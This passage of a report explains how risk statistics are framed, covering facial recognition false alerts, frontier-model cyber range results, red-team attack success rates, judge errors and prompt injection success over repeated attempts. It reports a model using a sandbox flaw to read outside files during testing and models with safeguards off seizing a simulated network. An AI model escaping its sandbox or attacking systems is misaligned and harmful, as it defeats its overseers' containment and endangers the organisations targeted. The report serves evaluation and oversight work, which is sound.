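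Politicians can exploit this by choosing the form of the numbers they quote. In *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences*, Pedersen ran a survey experiment on a population-based sample and found that presenting the same number in different but equivalent forms had large effects on what citizens wanted from education and tax policy.

Official statistics offer a milder test, because statistical agencies are not usually trying to persuade anyone. In 2018, researchers showed 841 American adults the national figures for violent crime and infant deaths. Each person saw each figure in one of six forms and rated the risk from 0 to 10. The rate of violent crime was always the same, about 4 per 1,000 people, and the rate of infant deaths was always about 5.8 per 1,000 births. The average ratings were:

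| Form of the figure | Violent crime | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the country | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Per 1,000,000 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Per 100,000 (the usual form) | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Per 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Per 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Per person or per birth | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The crime ratings fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as denominator neglect predicts. But "4,000 per 1,000,000" and "4 per 1,000" differ by only 0.6 points, and for infant deaths the rate per million produced a lower rating than the rate per thousand. For both crime and infant deaths, only the decimal form, such as "0.004 per inhabitant", differed reliably from the usual one. On a separate scale, people also rated conditions in the country as better when they read about 4 crimes per 1,000 than when they read about 400 per 100,000, but there was no reliable difference for infant deaths.

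The researchers expected people who were comfortable with numbers to be less affected, but found no sign of this. However, participants rated their own numerical ability, and none of them were professionals. It would be unwise to assume that a regulator is immune, or to expect a large effect.

Very low rates and very large totals need the most care. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful and a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, a critic can report "100,000 harmful conversations a year" and the company can report a rate of "0.0001 per conversation". Both are accurate. Based on the evidence from crime and infant deaths, the critic's version will probably sound worse to people who read only one of the two. "100 per million conversations, or about 100,000 a year" gives readers both the rate in whole numbers and the scale of the problem. Using the same base throughout a report also keeps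 readers from mistaking a switch from "per million" to "per thousand" for an improvement.

### Warnings about chatbots

Most research on documents about AI has instead examined whether describing the risks changes how people feel about a system. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people recruited online considered whether to use chatbots for health information. A baseline group saw only a generic disclaimer. The others first worked through one of four sets of cards describing the risks. The cards were either general or specific to health, and either did or did not explain how the technology produces the risks. Everyone then looked at five prepared conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

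The cards reduced trust by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and those specific to health reduced it further. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues' prediction, the cards did not make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with similar people in the baseline group, readers who already understood AI fairly well were more confident, while those who like analytical thinking less were less confident. The test of AI understanding had only two questions, so it was a very rough measure.

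Less trust is an improvement only if people trusted chatbots too much before, and the experiment had no correct level of trust to compare their answers with. It also did not measure whether participants would follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some of the effect may come from the activity rather than the information, because people with cards had to rate the importance of each risk and write down their thoughts, while the baseline group did neither. A long list of risks could similarly make a company board more wary of a product without making it any better at deciding which uses to allow.

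The experiment doesn't show whether presenting numbers differently helps people use base rates, because its four versions differed in subject and explanation, not in how they presented numbers. Its participants were users, not people who decide whether a system is safe enough to release. The Swiss executives make decisions for companies, but the problems they were given were about suppliers and soap. None of the experiments described here gave regulators or executives the same evidence about an AI risk in two formats and compared their judgments.

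Zhou and colleagues also review research suggesting that a document can change readers' trust in an AI system without improving their judgment. Explanations of a system's advice have made people rely on the advice more without helping them tell correct from incorrect advice. Certificates have raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. In some studies, information about a system's uncertainty has brought trust closer to the system's actual reliability.

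Developers could put such information in several standard documents. Impact assessment cards list an AI system's risks and encourage the people affected to think about them. Model cards are short descriptions published with models. But according to research cited by Zhou and colleagues, only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations. For most of those models, readers would therefore have no risk figures to interpret.

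## Evaluation results and alert systems

Few organizations that use AI to raise alerts publish enough for an outsider to work out how many of the alerts are wrong. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is an exception because it reports how many faces its live facial recognition cameras scan, how many alerts follow and how many of those are false. These figures come from real deployments, unlike those for the invented conversation monitor in the earlier examples.

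The cameras film everyone who walks through a marked area. Software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find, and scores how similar the faces are. If a score reaches a set threshold, an officer gets an alert, compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The watchlist includes people wanted for arrest and people the police only want to check are obeying court conditions.

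### One set of cameras, two error rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The false alerts amounted to 0.0003% of faces scanned, or 0.48% of alerts. The force's announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), used the 0.0003% figure and called it "exceptionally low".

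The chance of a false alert was about 1 in 315,000 for someone walking past a camera, but an officer looking at an alert faced a chance of about 1 in 208 that it was false. Both figures are correct, though the second is about 1,500 times the first. Even the second rate is very good, and far better than the conversation monitor's.

The Met was following the official definition of the false alert rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the national guidance for British forces, defines it as a share of everyone who passes the camera and recommends keeping it at 0.1% or less in most situations. The Met's cameras raised about 657 correct alerts per million faces. A false alert rate of 0.1% would add 1,000 false alerts per million, so a force could stay within the guidance while about 60% of its alerts were wrong.

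Rates per face also make individual failures hard to see. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of individual deployments, includes a day in Croydon, south London, when the cameras scanned 7,720 faces and raised 9 alerts, one of them false. The log gives the false alert rate as 0.01%, although 11% of that day's alerts were wrong. For a day in Uxbridge with one false alert among 12,308 faces, it gives 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure of 0.008%. Someone seems to have calculated the rate as a fraction and added a percent sign. Few readers would notice the error, because both percentages look close to zero. Writing the rate as "1 in 12,308" would have made the error less likely.

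An error rate can also mislead when its denominator is poorly labeled. The British Transport Police tell passengers that about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" by the Met's system is incorrect. The figure can only refer to faces scanned, because the system produces only about 2,000 matches a year. But most people would take a recognition to mean a match, and would therefore think the alerts were roughly a thousand times as reliable as they are.

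Police in Western Australia used the same denominator after a five-month facial recognition trial that ended in 2026. They divided 9 false alerts by 1,380,882 faces and announced an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes the calculation. The division is correct, but the share of alerts that were false must be much higher. Police reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If those were 278 different people, each found through one correct alert, about 3% of alerts were false.

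### Why the only alert at the stations was wrong

In February 2026, the British Transport Police began their own trial of live facial recognition at London railway stations. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reports that by the end of July, after 18 deployments, the total had passed 500,000 faces and the false alert was still the only one.

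The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes the closest comparison, a six-month pilot in Croydon. Both trials used fixed cameras instead of vans.

| | Met, Croydon | British Transport Police, stations |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 470,000 | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Correct alerts | Enough for over 170 arrests | 0 |
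| Share of alerts that were false | Under 1% | 100% |

The systems made mistakes at almost the same rate per face but differed in the number of correct alerts. That number depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera and how many of them the system recognizes. One false alert is a small share of the total if hundreds of people on the list walk past, but if none do, every alert is false, however accurate the software is.

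The transport police used a much smaller watchlist than the Met, whose list had about 17,000 to 18,000 names for most of 2026. Their list held only people wanted by their own force, and Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, describes it as limited to serious offenses such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that officers arrested four people wanted by other forces during the station deployments, so wanted people at the stations were not necessarily on the list.

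The share of alerts that are false depends on the crowd as well as the watchlist. On July 17, 2026, the Met scanned 28,555 faces in Brixton and got 25 alerts, all correct. On August 6, it scanned 28,189 faces near Leicester Square and got one alert, also correct. The threshold was the same on both days and the watchlists were almost the same size. Adding one false alert to each day would have made 4% of the Brixton alerts wrong and 50% of those at Leicester Square.

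A spokesperson for the transport police told Jaffer that the force had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. The threshold can't explain the contrast with Croydon, because the Met logged the same threshold, 0.64, for every deployment in 2026.

Another possibility is that wanted people did pass and the cameras missed them. Stations may have worse lighting or denser crowds than a shopping street. The published counts can't rule this out, since nobody records the wanted people the system misses. The College of Policing explains how a police force can measure the system's sensitivity, which the College calls the true recognition rate. The force puts volunteers, such as police staff, on a special watchlist, has them walk past the cameras and calculates the share who set off an alert.

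The station cameras' single alert was false, but one alert is too small a sample to justify quoting a 100% error rate. The result is statistically compatible with a system whose alerts are nearly always false, and also with one whose alerts are right more than nine times out of ten. The half a million faces scanned are a large enough sample to show that correct alerts were rare. At the Met's rate, they would have produced about 330 correct alerts, and they produced none. Even allowing for luck, the true rate of correct alerts at the stations was probably below 6 per million faces, about a hundredth of the Met's.

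### How the police and their critics count

The Met's supporters and opponents mostly agree on the counts and divide them by different things:

| Claim | Counted out of |
|---|---|
| The Met's false alert rate is 0.0003% | Faces scanned |
| Most people whom the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest | People flagged |
| The Met made three arrests for every 10,000 people scanned | Faces scanned |
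| The station trial had a "100% fail rate" | Alerts, of which there was one |

The second claim, from Big Brother Watch (2025), fits the Met's figures, since 962 arrests are 46% of 2,077 alerts. But an alert for a sex offender who is obeying a court order is correct, even though it leads to no arrest. A reader who takes "not wanted for arrest" to mean "wrongly identified" would overestimate the share of false alerts about a hundredfold.

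The third claim, from South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, makes the technology sound ineffective by dividing arrests by the size of the whole crowd. Almost everyone in any crowd is innocent, so the figure would be tiny even for a perfect system. The figure is still useful for weighing the arrests against the privacy of everyone scanned.

The fourth comes from Big Brother Watch (2026) and is almost worthless as an error rate, for the reason already given. A better argument for the group is that the station trial cost about £321,000, took nearly 100 hours of officers' time and led to no arrests through the cameras. Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner who now works for a facial recognition company, told the Guardian that the trial "doesn't appear to have been very fruitful". For a minister deciding whether to pay for more cameras, the number of correct alerts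 matters more than either error rate.

These rates don't measure what a false alert does to the person flagged. Of the ten people falsely flagged in the Met's reporting year, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. South West Londoner reports that in February 2024, before that year began, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

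The Met's alerts used to be less reliable. In a deployment in early 2020, 7 out of 8 were false. South West Londoner reports that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% that year to 0.56% in 2025, a drop of 99.36%. The improvement is much too large to be chance, but eight alerts are too few to support such a precise figure. The underlying rate in 2020 could have been anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. Better software is only one possible reason. A higher threshold, a longer watchlist or a crowd with more wanted people in it would each have lowered the share.

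### False alerts and ethnicity

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's facial recognition system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied in its report, quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The 80% is the share of false alerts that involved Black people. To find out whether the system treats people unequally, a reader needs the reverse, the share of Black passers-by who got a false alert. That depends on how many of the 3,147,436 faces belonged to Black people. Neither side gave that number in these statements, and it makes a great difference:

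| If this share of the faces belonged to Black people | False alerts per million Black people | False alerts per million others |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The Met is right that ten cases are few, but even a small sample can show a large difference. The usual 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance would be statistically significant if fewer than about 44% of the faces belonged to Black people. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. The Met tends to deploy in areas where the share is higher, but an average of 44% seems unlikely.

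The Met may have made a different comparison, for example with the people on its watchlist. A false alert happens only when a passer-by resembles a face on the list. If the list has a disproportionate number of Black people on it, Black passers-by are more likely to be mistaken for someone, even if the software is equally accurate for everybody. Big Brother Watch's head of investigations told South West Londoner something similar, blaming both the choice of watchlist and the technology. If so, the software could pass a fairness test while the police's use of it still produced unequal results.

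Laboratory evidence has not settled the argument either. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Met and South Wales Police and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and affected significantly more Black people than white or Asian people. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge welcomed the results as a substantial improvement in accuracy. But Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised the UK government on facial recognition, says in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the Met's claims of no bias "are not substantiated by the facts in that report".

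Fussey's objection is plausible on statistical grounds alone. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect. A test that finds no significant difference at a threshold of 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, though it is good evidence that few people in any group will be wrongly flagged at that setting.

### From the test to the real world

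The laboratory's overall error rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Computer Weekly reported that the software wrongly matched 1 person in 6,000 with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, the Met's 3,147,436 faces would have produced about 525 false alerts, but the Met recorded 10, although its watchlists are now larger.

The higher threshold probably explains much of the gap. Some of it may come from how errors are counted. Laboratory testers know who everyone is, so they catch every error. On the street, a false alert is recorded only if an officer recognizes it as false, and the Met classes some "unconfirmed" alerts as true. A briefing that quoted the laboratory's figure without its threshold would have been wrong about the Met's cameras by a factor of about fifty.

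Evaluations of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have the same limitation and usually lack a field record to check them against. A typical result is a pass rate, the share of test runs in which a model completed a task. The denominator is the number of runs the evaluators set up, so the rate does not measure how many people will try the same task with the released model, or under what conditions.

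A December 2026 report shows how much can depend on those conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had two OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. (A cyber range is a practice network for attackers and defenders.) The network was well secured, and the institute had not planted a weakness for the models to find.

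"100% success on the hardest test" would be an accurate summary, but a reader could easily take it to mean that these models can break into any company. The summary should also say that the institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. All three made success easier than it would be for a criminal using the public version of the model against a company with a security team.

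A report that gives a success rate for completed runs should also say how many runs were started. If evaluators start ten runs, two crash for technical reasons and the model succeeds in the other eight, its success rate is 8 out of 8 or 8 out of 10, depending on whether the crashes are counted. Leaving them out is reasonable if they had nothing to do with the model, but readers need to know how many there were to judge that. The number of runs also limits what evaluators can conclude from a perfect score. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and twenty out of twenty with one as low as 86%.

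Even a precise pass rate is only one part of an estimate of harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people a year each try once to use a model to break into a company. If safeguards stop 95% of them and security teams stop 80% of the rest, 10 attacks succeed. With 100,000 attempts, 1,000 would succeed, but the model's cyber range result would be the same. Red-team tests can help estimate the share of attempts that safeguards stop, but not the number of attempts.

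### Why a capability can matter without a frequency

A regulator should consider the cyber range results even before anybody has measured how often such attacks happen. Base rates come from the past, and a new capability can change them. If no model could break into a well-secured network last year, the number of companies that lost data to one last year is a poor guide to next year. A reliable frequency could be measured only after attacks had happened.

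GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on the same range. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The change from never to always is more useful to a regulator than the 100% success rate alone, as long as the models were tested under the same conditions. If the setup mistake helped only the newer models, it might explain part of the improvement.

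The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. This suggests that cost will not stop many would-be attackers, though it doesn't show how many people will attempt an attack. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

A capability result is a good reason to test safeguards harder, restrict access or warn the companies that might be targets, since these steps make sense if a serious attack is merely possible, but it is a poor basis for telling a minister how many attacks to expect. By contrast, the facial recognition figures show how often the system made errors in use, but not what it could do with a different watchlist, threshold or crowd.

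### What evaluators should disclose

Well before these results, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a single average hides where a system fails. They recommended breaking results down by the features that make a task easy or hard, and publishing the result for each test item so that others can do their own analysis.

A report on a cyber range would list the starting access, cost and outcome of each run. A reader could then see whether the models still succeeded without the extra access, if any runs lacked it. The Met's log is a good example. It has a row for every deployment, so an outsider can compare Brixton with Leicester Square, or notice that the rate for Uxbridge is a hundred times too low.

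The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further and asks for specific information. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. For each relevant evaluation, the report must describe the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and what it did to bring out the model's full ability. The report should also compare the scores with human performance where possible, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random selection is valuable because developers could otherwise pick flattering samples.

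These requirements would cover most of what a reader needs to interpret the cyber range result. The code also asks developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and to estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is. But the estimate can be in words, so a developer could call a harm "unlikely" without giving a number or the group of cases it would refer to, and the AI Office would have no base rate to examine.

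The College of Policing's guidance defined the false alert rate, so forces calculate it in the same way and outsiders can compare them. But it defined only the rate per face scanned, which is the figure the Met advertises. A regulator writing similar rules for AI monitors should ask for the errors per case scanned and per alert, along with the counts behind both.

### The cyber range result, rewritten

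A regulator who reads only the headline of an evaluation should still come away with the right idea of what happened. That means putting the main conditions in the first sentence and not in an appendix. The blanks below are for the number of runs, which belongs beside any pass rate:

> With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-secured company network that nobody is actively defending. It did this without human help in all ___ completed runs, out of ___ started, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. The network was simulated, and a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than we intended. We expect a lower success rate against a company with an active security team, but we have not measured it. We are reporting this result because earlier models could not do this and because an attempt is cheap. The result does not show how many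 people will attempt such attacks.

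## Red-team findings

Red teams sometimes look for a single example of a failure and sometimes measure how often attacks succeed. A single example can be useful without a failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports the safety tests done before the model's September release. During outside testing, a partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. One confirmed case proves that the flaw exists, and engineers can fix it without knowing whether the model would exploit it in one run out of ten or one in a million.

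Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and do not object to it. They criticize how developers and researchers use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. They say such comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. They found well-known studies that failed each condition.

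Even a sound attack success rate measures the share of the testers' goals on which the attack succeeded, not how often ordinary use leads to harm. It would show how often the model complies with users' harmful requests only if the testers drew their goals at random from those requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that people who compile lists of goals often use rather arbitrary rules of thumb instead, in which case the rate applies only to the goals on the list.

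### How many tries count as one

Suppose testers have 10 goals and try the same 5 attacks on each, which makes 50 attempts. Eight attempts succeed, spread over 6 of the goals, and the most effective attack works on 3 goals. The same results can produce at least three rates:

| Counting rule | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 8 of 50, or 16% |
| Share of goals achieved by the best single attack | 3 of 10, or 30% |
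| Share of goals achieved by at least one attack | 6 of 10, or 60% |

Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both the best-attack rule and the at-least-one rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation.

One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new method achieved 89% of its goals against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method achieved 31%. The established method got one response per goal. The new one got 392, and a scoring program picked the most promising for the judge to rule on. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 tries is

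$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98$$

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can look almost infallible if it is tried many times and a single success is enough to count. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates measured in different ways to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The new attack method may still be better, but comparing 89% with 31% doesn't establish that.

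The 98% figure applies to a single goal with a 1% chance of success per try, and applying the same formula to an average across goals would be a mistake. Suppose red-team attempts against two models each succeed on 10% of single tries. With the first model, every goal has a 10% chance of success per try, so after 50 tries on each goal, the testers will have succeeded on more than 99% of them. With the second, attempts always succeed on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, so the rate stays at 10% however long the testers continue. A report that gives only the single-try rate makes these models look identical.

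Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate attacks do better than asking again. They sent 160 requests without any attack to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 published attack methods on the same model. The best reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Llama 2 is also a 2023 model, so the 83% doesn't show how current models behave. But a new attack that gets 50 tries at a request needs to beat 50 plain tries at the same request before anyone can credit its success to the method.

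Chu and colleagues meant their requests to break AI companies' usage policies, but some did not clearly do so. One only asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven and would not in two. Chu and colleagues had treated a success rate of over 80% in this category as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but much of it may just be models answering questions they were allowed to answer. For the same reason, a higher rate for one type of harm than another may only mean that the testers wrote easier requests for it.

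### When the judge is wrong

Testers rarely read every response themselves. They often leave it to a judge, usually another AI model, which misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. The rate they should expect to see is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Each system gives a harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. One still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The error rates below follow from those figures:

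| Per 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 (76%) | 45 (90%) |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 (16%) | 15 (30%) |
| Observed attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Something like this probably happens in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% and 36%. A buyer looking for the safer model would have chosen Haiku based on the first judge and Sonnet based on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

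Judge errors distort the measured rate of harm far more when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs a judge on 100,000 responses from ordinary use, 100 of which are harmful. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 90 of the harmful responses and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged responses (1.8%) are harmful. A report that gave the share of responses flagged, 5.1%, as the rate of harm would overstate the true rate of 0.1% by a factor of about 50.

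On a red-team test where half of the responses are harmful, the same judge would label 47.5% as harmful, slightly below the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper about finding posts that break a platform's rules, shows that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of violations when they are rare and understates it when they are common. This judge switches from overstating to understating when a third of responses are harmful. As with the conversation monitor, a good result on a balanced test set does not reliably predict performance in ordinary use.

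Repeated tries make a false positive more likely on each goal. If a perfectly safe model got 50 tries at each goal and this judge's errors were independent, the judge would count at least one response as a success on 92% of the goals. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that misreads one answer is likely to misread similar ones. Still, some of the 83% for plain requests could be judge error.

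### Correcting for the judge

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula around:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

For the 100,000 responses, this gives

$$\frac{0.05085 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.001$$

which is 100 in 100,000, the correct answer. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, with error rates estimated from a set of responses that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends giving the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

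The interval matters a lot for rare harms. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless responses and the judge wrongly flags 50 of them. The judge's true false positive rate could then be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.5%. At 3.7%, the correction gives about 1,600 harmful responses in 100,000, and at 6.5% it gives a negative number. To estimate the false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 180,000 harmless responses, which is more than the company had. On the red-team test, where half of the responses are harmful, the same uncertainty only moves the corrected rate between 49% and 51%.

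For rare harms, it makes more sense for people to read the responses the judge flags. They would find the 90 harmful responses among the 5,085 flagged, and dividing 90 by the judge's 90% sensitivity gives an estimated total of 100. The company would still need enough known harmful examples to measure the sensitivity.

The correction also assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the judge does only slightly better, the formula divides by a number close to zero. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 50%, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in such cases.

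Error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. A company could reuse its labels for a new model only if the judge made mistakes equally often on both models, and it did not for the systems that scored 46% and 60%. Labels from a convenient sample can also mislead, because the content that matters most may be harder to judge.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that carry out transactions, discusses a judge that reported a failure rate of 0%. No formula can recover the true rate from that result, because a flawless system would produce it and so would a judge that misses every failure. Setting an upper limit on the true rate requires labels from people. For example, if labels show that a judge catches 20% of failures, and it flags none of 1,000 responses, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

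### Low rates and persistent attackers

An attacker who can keep trying creates the opposite danger, because a low success rate per attempt can obscure a high chance of eventual success. Much of the evidence concerns prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. VentureBeat reported that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

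Anthropic's later system cards give both rates. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and new ones in the September card. The safeguards in this table are probes that check what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and all of the results are for the model with its "thinking" mode on:

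| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| July, without probes | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| July, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, without probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, without probes | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, with probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

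In July, about 45 of the attacker's 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and these broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have broken about two thirds of them, so some scenarios were much weaker than others. Readers therefore can't work out the success rate over many attempts from the average per attempt, and developers need to report it.

Much of the increase from July to September probably comes from a change in the tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model became easier to attack. The September tests copied a feature of the real product, which passes some requests to an older model when a filter detects a risk of misuse. Claude Opus 4.8, which had done much worse in the July tests, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. The September figures are therefore better evidence about the product than the July figures, but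 worse evidence about Opus 5 itself.

Which model looked safer depended on the attacker. Against the original attacker, without probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, 90.93% succeeded on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. The older model distorts this comparison too, because all of the successful attacks in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 came through responses from Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, as it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

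The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In a separate test where agents operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Fable 5.1's 2 successes came in different scenarios, while all 5 of Opus 5's came in the same one, so Fable 5.1 did better per attempt but worse per scenario. Anthropic rightly says that the per-attempt difference is no more than noise.

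### Choosing the denominator

Which rate a decision maker should ask for depends on the decision:

| Question | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does this flaw need fixing? | One confirmed example |
| How many agents might a mass emailing compromise? | Share of attempts that succeed, times the number of agents that read the emails |
| Could someone who keeps trying get into our system? | Share of scenarios broken within a stated number of attempts |
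| Is the new version safer than the old one? | Either rate, with the same goals, attempts and attacker, and judge errors checked for each version |
| How many successful attacks should we expect this year? | Neither rate alone, because it depends on how many attacks people make |

At the September rate with probes (0.39%), the mass emailing would compromise about 4 agents per 1,000 on average. A particular email's result could be far from that average, since the email might fail on every agent or work on a large share of those that read it.

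News reports often leave out the denominator. A 2026 VentureBeat headline put hijackings of Anthropic's browser agent at 31% before safeguards took effect. The July card shows that this was a share of attempts against Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%) within 10 attempts each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, 1 attempt in 1,290 (0.08%) succeeded. A security team could quote any of these percentages from the same test, but only the last describes the agent with those safeguards. VentureBeat also compared other companies' documents and found that OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection and that neither Google nor Meta showed how success rose with repeated attempts.

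Anthropic argues that its tests are harder on the model than real attacks would be, because Gray Swan trained its attackers on the same scenarios that it used for the test, while real attackers don't know the details of the system and risk detection each time they try. This is a good reason not to read "40 of 40" as a forecast, but a weaker reason to rely on the low rates, because a real attacker may also be more skilled than the testers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, made this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. Those failures suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 for similar attempts, but they put no upper limit on a better attacker's success rate. Gray Swan's stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 with probes from 0.39% to 18.21%.

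### A system card result, rewritten

An executive deciding whether to let a coding agent read outside material might see the September result for Opus 5 as "attack success rate with safeguards: 0.39%". A more useful version would be:

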